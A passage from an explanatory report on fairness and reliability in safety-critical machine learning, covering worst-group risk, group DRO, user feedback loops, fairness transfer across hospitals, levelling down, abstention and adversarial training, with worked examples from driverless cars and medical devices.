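Crash data describe a system's past, and the mix of people it encounters may change. If its risk is low enough for every group, the system will meet its safety target under any mix, even if the groups' risks are unequal. This follows mathematically, provided each group's risk stays the same. Another argument is that badly served people leave, which deprives the system of data about them. This applies to passengers and some patients, but hardly to pedestrians. Evidence from medicine also suggests that fairness depends on reliability, since some models that were fair where researchers built them became unfair in another hospital or a few years later.

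### When the mix of people changes

In the earlier example of a driverless car, children made up 3% of encounters, and the total of 1.27 dangerous failures per 100,000 encounters met the target of 1.5. Suppose the company expands into streets around schools and children rise to 20% of encounters. With the same rates of 10 for children and 1 for adults, the total becomes

R = 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 1 = 2.8 per 100,000

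The car now misses its target by a wide margin, although nothing about the car has changed. It misses the target whenever children make up more than about 5.6% of encounters.

Two results describe how the total R = Σ w(g) × r(g) depends on the mix, where w(g) is a group's share of encounters and r(g) is its risk:

- **The total is the same under every mix exactly when all groups bear equal risk.** If every r(g) equals r, then R = r × Σ w(g) = r. Conversely, a mix made up only of group g has R = r(g), so if R never changes, all the r(g) must be equal.
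- **The highest total over all mixes is the worst-group risk.** R can't exceed max r(g) × Σ w(g) = max r(g), and a mix made up only of the worst-off group reaches it.

The second result matters more for reliability, because a reliable system performs as required, and the target here is a total no higher than 1.5, even if the total varies. The car meets this target under every mix of groups exactly when its worst-group risk is no higher than 1.5. A car with a risk of 2 for everybody treats the groups equally and has a stable total, but it always misses the target. A car with a risk of 1.4 for children and 0.2 for adults exposes children to seven times the adults' risk, but it meets the target under every mix.

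So the argument holds if fairness means a low worst-group risk, but fails if it means equality. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, a guide for medical researchers, uses the first meaning. It recommends that a predictor perform well for all subpopulations, which makes the predictor less sensitive to demographic change.

The groups do not have to be demographic. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered, and the sizes of those groups can change as clinical practice evolves.

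### Training a model for its worst group

Developers can aim for a low worst-group risk directly. Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise its average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of L(g, θ)

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and L(g, θ) is its average loss on group g. By the second result above, this is the same as preparing for the worst possible mix of groups.

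Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave a practical method:

1. Developers label each training example with its group and give every group a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. The training program takes an example and calculates the model's loss on it.
3. It multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.
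4. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.
5. It repeats this with further examples.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 0.1, one update for each group moves the weights to 0.48 and 0.52. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach about 0.83 after 20 updates for each group. In practice, the second group's loss falls as training puts more weight on its errors, and the weights settle.

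Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading clue works for most examples. For Waterbirds, they placed photographs of birds on new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. The CelebA task is to identify the hair colour of celebrities, and few of the men are blond. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, and words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. The table also includes a simpler remedy, which draws training examples from every group equally often.

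| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, ordinary training | 97.0 | 94.9 | 82.8 |
| Average, group DRO | 93.5 | 92.9 | 81.4 |
| Worst group, ordinary training | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Worst group, equal sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Worst group, group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 11 to 41 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points. But the average is weighted by the original mix of groups. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both Waterbirds models, the group DRO model becomes more accurate overall once waterbirds on land make up about 12% of images.

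These gains required penalising large parameters or stopping training early. Otherwise, a large neural network can memorise its training data, including the rare examples, so its training loss is near zero for every group and changing the group weights has almost no effect. When Sagawa and colleagues trained without either safeguard, group DRO got only 41.1% of the worst group right on CelebA, the same as ordinary training.

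Results on hospital records were much less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths, long stays and readmissions from the records of 212,140 patients in one database and about 52,000 intensive-care patients in two others. With few exceptions, neither group DRO nor the alternatives improved on ordinary training, overall or for particular groups of patients.

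The difference probably arises because a model can stop relying on a misleading background, but weighting can't supply information that the records lack. Pfohl and colleagues suggest collecting more data or reducing the noise in it. Detecting a child who takes up few pixels in a camera image is probably more like the hospital case than the waterbirds case.

Recent work has found further gains, but also drops in accuracy on some datasets. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports fairly consistent improvements from group DRO, though the majority groups lost accuracy on one artificial dataset. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), robust training methods raised overall accuracy on CelebA by at least 11 points, but on Waterbirds they ranged from having almost no effect to lowering it by 15 points.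 *STaR-DRO* (2026) applied DRO to a language model with 70 billion parameters. Standard DRO reduced the model's losses compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and a new way of weighting the groups reduced them by a further 34.4% on average.

In driving, *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025) uses distributionally robust optimisation to plan for errors in the car's perception, rather than to protect groups of people. A planner that leaves more room when perception is uncertain could still help children if the car's perception of them is less certain.

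### What training for the worst group cannot cover

Group DRO protects only against changes in the proportions of the groups that developers named. If they name children and adults, the method does not specifically protect wheelchair users. Some newer methods train without group labels, but *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares still use group information to choose the final model.

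The people within a named group can also change. Suppose a car's training images of children come mostly from summer, and in winter the children wear dark coats. Their share of encounters is the same, but their risk may rise. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested changes of this kind by altering which minority examples went into training and which into testing. Existing robust methods consistently failed, while a new version that also prepares for changes within groups performed well. It allows for a change of size

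ε(g) = ε / √n(g)

where n(g) is the number of training examples from the group and ε is a setting that the developers choose. A group with 100 examples therefore gets ten times the allowance of a group with 10,000, because a small sample is a poorer guide to what the group looks like.

Very small groups remain a problem. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), women with squamous cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer, had only five training scans. The paper also warns that on small datasets the group weights can collapse onto a single difficult group, so it adds a term that pulls them back towards equal values. This makes training more stable, but five scans still can't represent all women with this cancer.

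A model can have good results for every group and still serve some patients badly. *DuetMoE* (Tian, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that groups with similar averages can contain large differences between individuals. If badly served patients become more common within a group, the group's risk rises, and so does the total risk.

### When badly served people leave

The feedback argument starts with people's response to errors. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that developers retrain each round on data from its current users. For each group,

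users next round = users now × ν(risk) + b

where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as their risk rises, and b is the number of newcomers. If the share who leave equals the error rate, the number of users settles at b divided by the error rate. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with a 5% error rate settles at 20,000 users and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000. The second group then supplies only 9% of the data, although it makes up half of the newcomers.

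In this model, a service that starts out fair can become unfair. Suppose half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and the service gives everyone the average of what its users want. Each person's loss is the squared distance from the answer they want. At first the answer is 0, which suits both groups equally. If the +1 group happens to reach 51%, the answer moves to 0.02 and that group keeps slightly more of its members. With ν = exp(−loss) and equal numbers of newcomers, its share rises to about 51.1% in the next round. Its lead initially grows by about a tenth each round, and the answer keeps moving towards +1.

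Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that began about equally accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations slightly reduced the data on one group, and each retraining then favoured the other. In most runs, the shrinking group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in their example almost no data on that group remained after 500. A form of DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. This version doesn't need group labels, because it gives extra weight to any example with a high loss.

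Hashimoto and colleagues also had people type tweets written in African-American or Standard American English using autocomplete software, and collected feedback from 1,000 users. Under DRO, satisfaction in the African-American English group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software rose from 70% to 85%. If those shares held in every round, the average user in this group would stay about twice as long. But the researchers asked users only once whether they would continue, and simulated retention over time instead of observing it.

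The model describes pedestrians poorly. They don't choose to be near a driverless car, and a child whom the car often misses still has to cross the road. The car's cameras also record people whether or not they are satisfied. A similar loop could arise if a company used its own detector to select training images, because people the detector missed would drop out of the data. Wheelchair users might also avoid streets where cars had frightened them. The simulation provides no evidence that either of these happens.

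Some patients can stop using a system more easily than others. Someone in intensive care can't refuse the oximeter, and its calibration curve doesn't change with each patient. But a person with diabetes can stop using an insulin pump that gives too many false alarms, and a patient can skip the next eye screening. Passengers can leave most easily. When a badly served group leaves, the average risk among the remaining users falls, so a company that tracks only the average will see an improvement.

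Serious failures can also produce the data and pressure that lead to repairs. Uber changed how its software tracked objects after the fatal crash in Tempe. But this happens only when someone notices the failure. An oximeter that misses low oxygen leaves no record of its error unless a doctor orders an arterial blood test.

Hashimoto and colleagues note that their method can't easily distinguish a minority from corrupted or mislabelled examples, since both have high losses. They also call it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and criminal justice, where the groups it protects may differ from those with a history of unfair treatment.

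### A fairness rule can do harm later

Preventing people from leaving is one reason to make a system fairer, but some fairness rules make a group worse off over time. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed this with a model of bank loans. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score, while defaulting lowers it. The change in a group's average score is

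Δμ = Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average effect of a loan on their scores.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. If the bank lends only to the safest 20, the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If a rule of equal lending rates makes the bank lend to the safest 50, the average rises by only 6 points. If the rule requires 80 loans, the average falls by 12 points.

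Liu and colleagues proved that requiring a bank to lend to each group at the same rate can raise a group's average credit score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The same is true of equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay. A bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that every loan profitable to the bank also helps the borrower on average. The fairness rules cause harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because without the rules it would make too few loans to that group.

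How far this applies to critical autonomous systems depends on how their decisions affect people. Correctly detecting a pedestrian does not harm that pedestrian, so a higher detection rate has no equivalent of a loan default. Insulin is more like a loan because the same dose can help one patient and endanger another. If a glucose sensor reads too high in one group, requiring the controller to respond to high readings equally often in every group could cause overdoses in that group.

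Fairness rules can instead target the later outcome. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a solution with unfair long-term effects below a limit set by the user. The algorithm needs enough data to find a fair solution, and developers have to know how a decision affects people later, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for a new medical device.

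### Fair in one hospital and unfair in the next

The invariance result depends on the assumption that each group's risk stays the same when the mix of groups changes. This assumption often fails when a medical model is used in a new place, and the risk can change much more for some groups than for others.

For *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions using 12,024 cases from two US states. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three suggestions. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on further American cases, so a tester could reasonably have called the model fair. The difference was 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

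Several things had changed at once. The Colombian patients were slightly older. Among older women, eczema and psoriasis were less common and sun-related skin damage was more common. The photographs also differed, even for patients of similar age with the same diagnosis. For one common condition in older women, a typical American case contained three images and a typical Colombian case contained five.

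According to Schrouff and colleagues, equal error rates carry over to a new place if the model's inputs follow the same distribution in both places among people with the same group and true diagnosis. Psoriasis in women over 65, for instance, would have to look alike in both sets of photographs. If only the number of older women or the frequency of psoriasis changes, the error rates for each diagnosis stay the same. The model's overall accuracy for each group can still change, because some diagnoses are harder than others.

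A second test moved a model only between units of the same hospital. The model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. The team trained it on 80% of the 17,641 patients in general units, kept the rest for tuning and testing, and ran it on 10,442 patients in heart units. The accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but for patients aged 45 to 64 the model went from worse than average in the general units to better than average in the heart units.

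Making a model fairer in one hospital unit can make it less fair in another. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups, which cut the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 to 0.8 points. In the heart units, the gap grew to 11.4 points after the adjustment.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens more widely. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, by race, by sex, and by sex and race together). They ran the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere.

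Fairness was much less predictable. For fluid around the lungs, the models with the smallest gaps between age groups in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.98. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

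In one example, a model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared sick men and women there at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points. The error rate was 0.8 points higher than at Stanford for men and 3.9 points higher for women, so the model was more dangerous for both, especially women.

Group DRO and similar methods could close the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall performance, but this did not guarantee small gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found a better way to choose a model, by testing how accurately a second program could predict a patient's age, race or sex from the features the model had learned. Models whose features revealed the least about these attributes tended to have smaller gaps in new places than models chosen for the smallest gap in Boston. A plausible reason is that a model that recognises age can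 use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis, and the shortcut stops working where age and disease are related differently.

Some unfairness persists from one place to another. The pedestrian detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than adults in nearly every dataset. This is to be expected if size is the main cause, because children are smaller than adults in every city. Fairness that developers achieve by adjusting a model to local data seems less likely to persist than unfairness with a physical cause.

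### Fairness that drifts after deployment

A model can also become unfair while it stays in the same place. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this "fairness drift", meaning that a model's performance changes differently for different groups over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, measured it in 1,739,666 operations on US veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then checked the models every quarter until 2023.

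All three models became less accurate, and the accuracy gap between men and women widened in all three. In the pneumonia model, accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for white patients.

The changing mix of men and women can't explain the decline in accuracy. Women's share of the operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5%, and the models were initially more accurate for women, by 12.5 percentage points for the death model. If accuracy had stayed the same for each sex, this shift would have raised the death model's overall accuracy by about half a point. Overall accuracy fell instead, so the model must have become less accurate for men, women or both. In this case, protecting the model against a changing mix of men and women would have done little to keep it reliable.

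Davis and colleagues also tested models that they updated whenever the overall match between predicted and actual risk worsened. For readmissions, the updates brought the accuracy gap between men and women back to near its original size. For deaths, they only slowed its growth, and for pneumonia they made no clear difference. The updated pneumonia model was more accurate than the original for both Black and white patients, but the gap that had opened between the two groups remained.

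The gap between groups sometimes narrowed only because a model got worse. The original pneumonia model's risk estimates deteriorated for men but not for women, which made the two groups more equal. Updating the model improved the estimates more for men than for women and left a larger gap than the original model had in later years.

These models advise doctors, who may notice a poor prediction, whereas an automatic controller would act on it. Checking the model regularly for each group is the obvious precaution, but it requires a lot of data. The veterans' hospitals performed about 3,700 operations on women per quarter, and fewer than 40 of these patients died within 30 days. If the model flagged 82% of those deaths in advance, a quarterly estimate of that percentage would have a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points.

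*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* uses the term "no-power zone" for groups too small for the data to reveal unfairness. Combining four quarters of data would halve the margin of error, but by then patients could have faced the problem for a year. A single hospital would have to wait much longer.

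## When making a system fairer makes it safer, and when it does not

Even a developer who could measure every group's risk would have to decide what to do when a change makes one group safer and another less safe. The developer can use simple arithmetic to check whether such a change lowers the total risk. Researchers have also found in practice that training a model for equal error rates can make every group worse off, and that three common engineering measures (abstaining when unsure, defending against deliberate attacks and shrinking a model to fit a small chip) can affect some groups much more than others. Most of these conflicts come from a poor method or a limited budget, and better sensors or data can often make every group safer.

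### The exact condition

Suppose a change lowers the rate of dangerous failures for children and raises it for adults. The total risk falls exactly when

children's share × fall in children's rate > adults' share × rise in adults' rate

In the earlier example, children made up 3% of a driverless car's encounters, and the car had 10 dangerous failures per 100,000 encounters with children and 1 per 100,000 with adults. If a change cuts the children's rate from 10 to 4, their contribution to the overall rate falls by 0.03 × 6 = 0.18. The overall rate then falls as long as the adults' rate rises by less than 0.18 / 0.97, or about 0.19.

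| Rates per 100,000 | Children | Adults | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1.27 |
| Both groups gain | 4 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.99 |
| Adults lose a little | 4 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Adults lose more | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.38 |
| Levelling down | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The change passes the test when adults lose only a little, but fails when they lose more. In the second case, over 10 million encounters, it would prevent 18 dangerous failures involving children and cause about 29 involving adults. Levelling down, which makes groups equal by making the better-off group worse off with no gain for the other, closes the gap completely here but makes the total number of dangerous failures almost eight times as high. Among the four changed systems, a smaller gap always goes with a higher total, so a developer who chose by the gap alone would pick the most dangerous one.

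The answer also depends on where the car drives. Near schools, where children might make up 20% of encounters, the adults' rate could rise by up to 1.5 without raising the total. The change that raises it by 0.3 would cut the total there from 2.8 to 1.84. A company could therefore be right to install a software update in only some districts.

The condition applies to dangerous failures rather than to all misses, so if a laser scanner backs up a camera, the camera can get somewhat worse at detecting adults without putting them in more danger. The condition also treats all failures as equally severe and judges a change only by the total. Some people would accept the change that fails the test, despite its higher total, because it cuts the highest risk faced by any group from 10 to 4.

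### Equality that makes people worse off

Common methods for making software fairer produce levelling down, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, describe as "fairness achieved by breaking the system". Developers usually look for the most accurate model whose error rates are equal across groups. The way to equalise the rates with the least loss of accuracy is to change the answers the model is least sure about, because many of those are wrong anyway. The method does this in both groups, changing some uncertain answers to help the worse-off group and others to hurt the better-off one.

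One example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose it identifies 90% of future cases in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Developers can raise the rate for Black patients to 80% by flagging more borderline patients, but going further would cause too many false alarms. To make the rates equal, they would then have to lower the rate for white patients to 80%. The software would miss 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient would benefit.

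Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both examples made the groups more equal by improving results for the worse-off group and worsening them for the better-off one. Developers can easily overlook the second effect because they often report only the difference between groups.

In image recognition, fairness methods can make models less accurate even for the worse-off group. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested published fairness methods on the CelebA photographs and compared each with the same kind of model trained without it. Averaged over 13 tasks, each of these methods lowered accuracy for both men and women. All but one also reduced the share of true cases that the models detected, although the usual fairness scores improved.

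As with group DRO, a large neural network can memorise its training images, so a rule requiring equal error rates across groups on those images has nothing to correct. The groups' error rates differ only on new images, which the methods did not use when enforcing fairness. Anything that makes the model worse overall, such as random noise during training, can still narrow the gap between groups.

Zietlow and colleagues had more success with extra training images, which they made by using an image generator to blend similar faces. With 10,000 real training images, average accuracy rose only slightly, from 89.4% to 89.6%, as did accuracy for the worse-off sex, from 85.7% to 85.9%. The equal opportunity difference got worse, from 23.2 to 24.7 percentage points, so a developer who judged by that measure would have rejected the better model. In the main comparison, the blended images also reduced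 the share of true cases that the models detected, which would be a serious drawback in a pedestrian detector.

The trade-off returned with four groups, defined by sex and by whether the person had the feature the model was looking for. With 160,000 training images, a version that concentrated on the weakest group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1% but lowered the average from 87.4% to 85.8%. This change fails the exact condition for the original mix of people, because the other groups lost more in total than the weakest group gained.

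Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. If the lung cancer software had to find at least 80% of future cases in each group, developers would improve it for Black patients and leave white patients at 90%. *OxEnsemble* (2025) applies this idea to medical images and warns that levelling down can be fatal there. On two collections of skin images, its method combined fairness and accuracy better than all the methods it was compared with.

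Levelling down also happens in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined software that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out who sees certain ads. The software reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it also made the ads more expensive, so fewer people saw them. The same could happen with a car or medical device, where the harm could be fatal, if a regulator set a target for the gap between groups but none for the level of safety.

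### Missing fewer children by braking more often

Lowering a pedestrian detector's confidence cut-off for small figures would make the car miss fewer children but also brake for more bollards and shadows. Unnecessary hard braking can injure the passengers or cause the vehicle behind to hit the car.

This conflict fits the exact condition if false alarms count as another source of risk. Suppose a lower cut-off for small figures cuts the children's rate from 10 to 4 and leaves the adults' rate unchanged, which lowers the total by 0.18 per 100,000 encounters. If one in 1,000 unnecessary hard brakings causes an injury, the change makes the system safer overall as long as it adds fewer than 180 hard brakings per 100,000 encounters, or about one in every 560 encounters.

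That figure holds only if an injury in a rear-end collision is as severe as a dangerous failure involving a child. Abrecht and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually multiply exposure by severity, while standard machine learning gives every example the same weight. If the failure involving a child is ten times as severe, the limit rises to 1,800 extra hard brakings. Developers can account for severity in training by weighting more severe cases more heavily or showing them to the model more often.

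For a given detector, no cut-off avoids the conflict, because lowering it never reduces false alarms. But the car could slow down gently for a doubtful figure and brake hard only for a probable one. In the earlier braking example, travelling at 30 instead of 40 km/h was enough to spare the child. Uber made the opposite compromise in Tempe by delaying emergency braking.

Using a separate threshold for each group has a similar drawback. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* studied models that give a list of possible answers instead of one. With separate thresholds, the lists contained the right answer more reliably for the worst-off group, but they also grew longer. In one test on the Waterbirds images, the average list grew from 1.08 to 1.28 answers for the worst-off group and from 0.98 to 1.21 for everyone. If a car's list includes both "child" and "bollard", the car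 has to slow down whichever the object is.

### Fairness measures that cannot all hold

Some conflicts are between one kind of fairness and another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered software that gives each person a probability of having some condition, and asked whether it could meet three requirements:

- The scores are accurate in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the condition, whichever group they belong to.
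- People who have the condition get the same average score in every group.
- People who don't have the condition get the same average score in every group.

They proved that all three can hold only if the software predicts perfectly or the condition is equally common in every group. A short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of a group that has the condition, x the average score of those who have it and y the average score of those who don't. If the scores are accurate, the average score in the group equals p, so

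p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

and therefore

y = p / (1 − p) × (1 − x)

If x is 0.6 in both groups, and the condition affects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, then y is 0.10 in the first and about 0.04 in the second. The two values of y can be equal only if x is 1, which makes y zero and the prediction perfect.

The theorem matters little if the only aim is to keep misses rare in every group. Developers can choose a cut-off for each group that lowers its miss rate to, say, 1%, and still keep the scores accurate. They give up only equal false-alarm rates across groups. That loss is small in eye screening, where a false alarm usually means another examination, but it matters more for an insulin pump, where wrongly suspending delivery can also cause harm.

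The theorem hardly applies to pedestrian detectors. Its third requirement compares people in different groups who don't have the condition, but a pedestrian detector's false alarms are shadows and signposts, which can't be grouped by age or skin tone. False alarms still limit how few people the car can miss, through the same conflict over the cut-off.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a related result about equalised odds, which requires both miss rates and false alarm rates to be equal across groups. A system that has to decide every case cannot always meet this requirement. Letting the system abstain from some cases can make equalised odds possible, but the paper warns that small groups bear more of the effects of abstaining.

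### Abstaining when unsure

Many safety-critical systems hand over to a person, or fall back on a cautious action, when their confidence is low. This works well if the system's confidence is usually low when it is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can work badly for groups on which a model is wrong with high confidence.

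One of their tests used chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs. A model that relies on tubes and other devices, like the earlier one that recognised chest drains, may classify an untreated patient as healthy with high confidence. If the model abstains when its confidence is low, it still makes those mistakes and hands over some cases it would have got right.

In an invented example of this effect, each answer's score is the model's confidence, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 1 for the majority and −0.25 for a minority. The model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1.

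| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it answers every case | 84% | 40% |
| Share of cases it answers when it can abstain | 52% | 33% |
| Accuracy on those cases | 96% | 32% |
| Wrong answers per 100 patients, before | 16 | 60 |
| Wrong answers per 100 patients, after | 2 | 23 |

Abstaining raises the accuracy of the remaining answers for the majority and lowers it for the minority. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric distributions with a shape like this one, whether a group's accuracy rises or falls depends on its accuracy before any abstaining.

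Although accuracy for the minority falls alarmingly, the number of wrong answers for the minority also falls, from 60 to 23. Abstaining can never add wrong answers, because it only removes answers. The minority becomes less safe only if whoever takes over the abstained cases does worse on them than the model would have, or if people trust the remaining answers more because they know the model abstains when unsure. Abstaining still benefits the majority more, removing 86% of its errors and 62% of the minority's.

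In tests, Jones and colleagues compared groups in five datasets of images and text. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose in all five. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-off group fell. On the chest X-rays and two other datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On the fifth, MultiNLI, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the cases, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose more, from 77% to 95%. When the researchers first used group DRO to train the models to be about equally accurate for every group, abstaining helped all the groups.

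Current models still abstain more often for some groups than others. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that match images to text descriptions, with confidence cut-offs meant to let them answer about 80% of cases. On the Waterbirds dataset, the share of images answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower for the worst-off group than overall. The confidence measure was how far the best answer's score exceeded the second best's. Using only the best answer's score narrowed the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the error rate on answered images by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

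On a second collection, which shows everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did much less to narrow the gap. Sahoo and colleagues also compared it with adding random noise to the confidence scores. Noise makes a model abstain more evenly because its abstentions no longer depend on the image, but it also lets more errors through, which is another form of levelling down. For one of the three models, some amount of noise did at least as well as the new score on both evenness and errors. The comparison is a useful test of any claim to have made abstaining fairer.

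When a system abstains, withholding its answer because it is unsure, what happens next matters as much as how often it abstains. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, studied hypothetical software that advises people on loans and on the risk of reoffending. They argue that abstaining more often leaves humans to judge members of under-represented groups without the software's help, and they prefer showing its answer with a warning. An intensive-care unit could likewise show an oxygen reading with a warning. But a driverless car has nobody to warn, and an insulin pump that suspends delivery whenever it is unsure would interrupt treatment most often for the patients whose glucose it reads least accurately.

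### Defending against deliberate attacks

Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network give a wrong answer. Abrecht and colleagues describe a patch that makes a car's software miss a stop sign. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the training program searches for the small change that does most damage to each image and then trains the network on the changed image:

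minimise over f: average of [ max over small changes δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f is the network, x an image and y its correct label.

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that this defence protects some kinds of object much better than others. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes.

| Error rate | Cats | Cars |
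|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, ordinary training | 11% | 2% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | about 34% | 6% |
| Attacked images, ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked images, adversarial training | 83% | 34% |

Adversarial training makes the network much worse at recognising cats in ordinary images and gives cat images little protection against attack. The classes are the same size, so rarity isn't the cause. Cats are harder to recognise, partly because they look like dogs.

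Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a model of two classes, one of which varies more. Suppose a network measures one feature, which averages −2 for an easy class and +2 for a hard one, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If the classes are equally common, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is −0.34. It misclassifies about 5% of the easy class and 12% of the hard one. If an attacker can shift the feature by up to 1 in either direction, the threshold that makes the fewest errors under attack is +0.24. Without an attack, that threshold misclassifies only 1.3% of the easy class but 19% of the hard one.

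A defence can move errors onto a class that was already hard to classify, even with unlimited data. This limit is fundamental for a network that separates the classes with a single threshold on one feature, but a network with more informative features could separate them better.

The experiments suggest that much of the gap depends on the method. Xu and colleagues gave the weakest classes more weight in training and allowed larger changes to their images. On CIFAR-10, the worst class's error rate under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5% and the average from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average error rate on ordinary images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. On photographs of house numbers, the same approach reduced both the average and worst-class error rates, with and without attacks. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports less success, because trying to even out the classes lowered overall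 accuracy or resistance to attack.

In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated how large a change 22 defended models are guaranteed to withstand for each class. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes, which the researchers see as a tension between robustness and fairness.

The detailed results support a more hopeful reading, in which the tension exists if fairness means equality but largely disappears if it means protecting whoever is worst off. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models, the one with the smallest gap, 0.11, scored only 0.05 for its weakest class. The model with the highest average had a gap of 0.32 but scored 0.34 for its weakest class. Models with higher averages mostly scored higher on their weakest class too.

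This evidence is all about classes of object, so it applies to groups of people only by analogy. The analogy would be fairly close for a detector that treats wheelchair users as a separate class and cannot reliably distinguish them from cyclists.

### Fitting the model onto a small chip

A car or medical device has limited memory, power and time, so engineers often shrink a neural network before installing it. Pruning sets most of the network's weights (the numbers it has learned) to zero, and quantisation stores each weight less precisely. A network can lose most of its weights with little effect on average accuracy, but its errors may be distributed differently.

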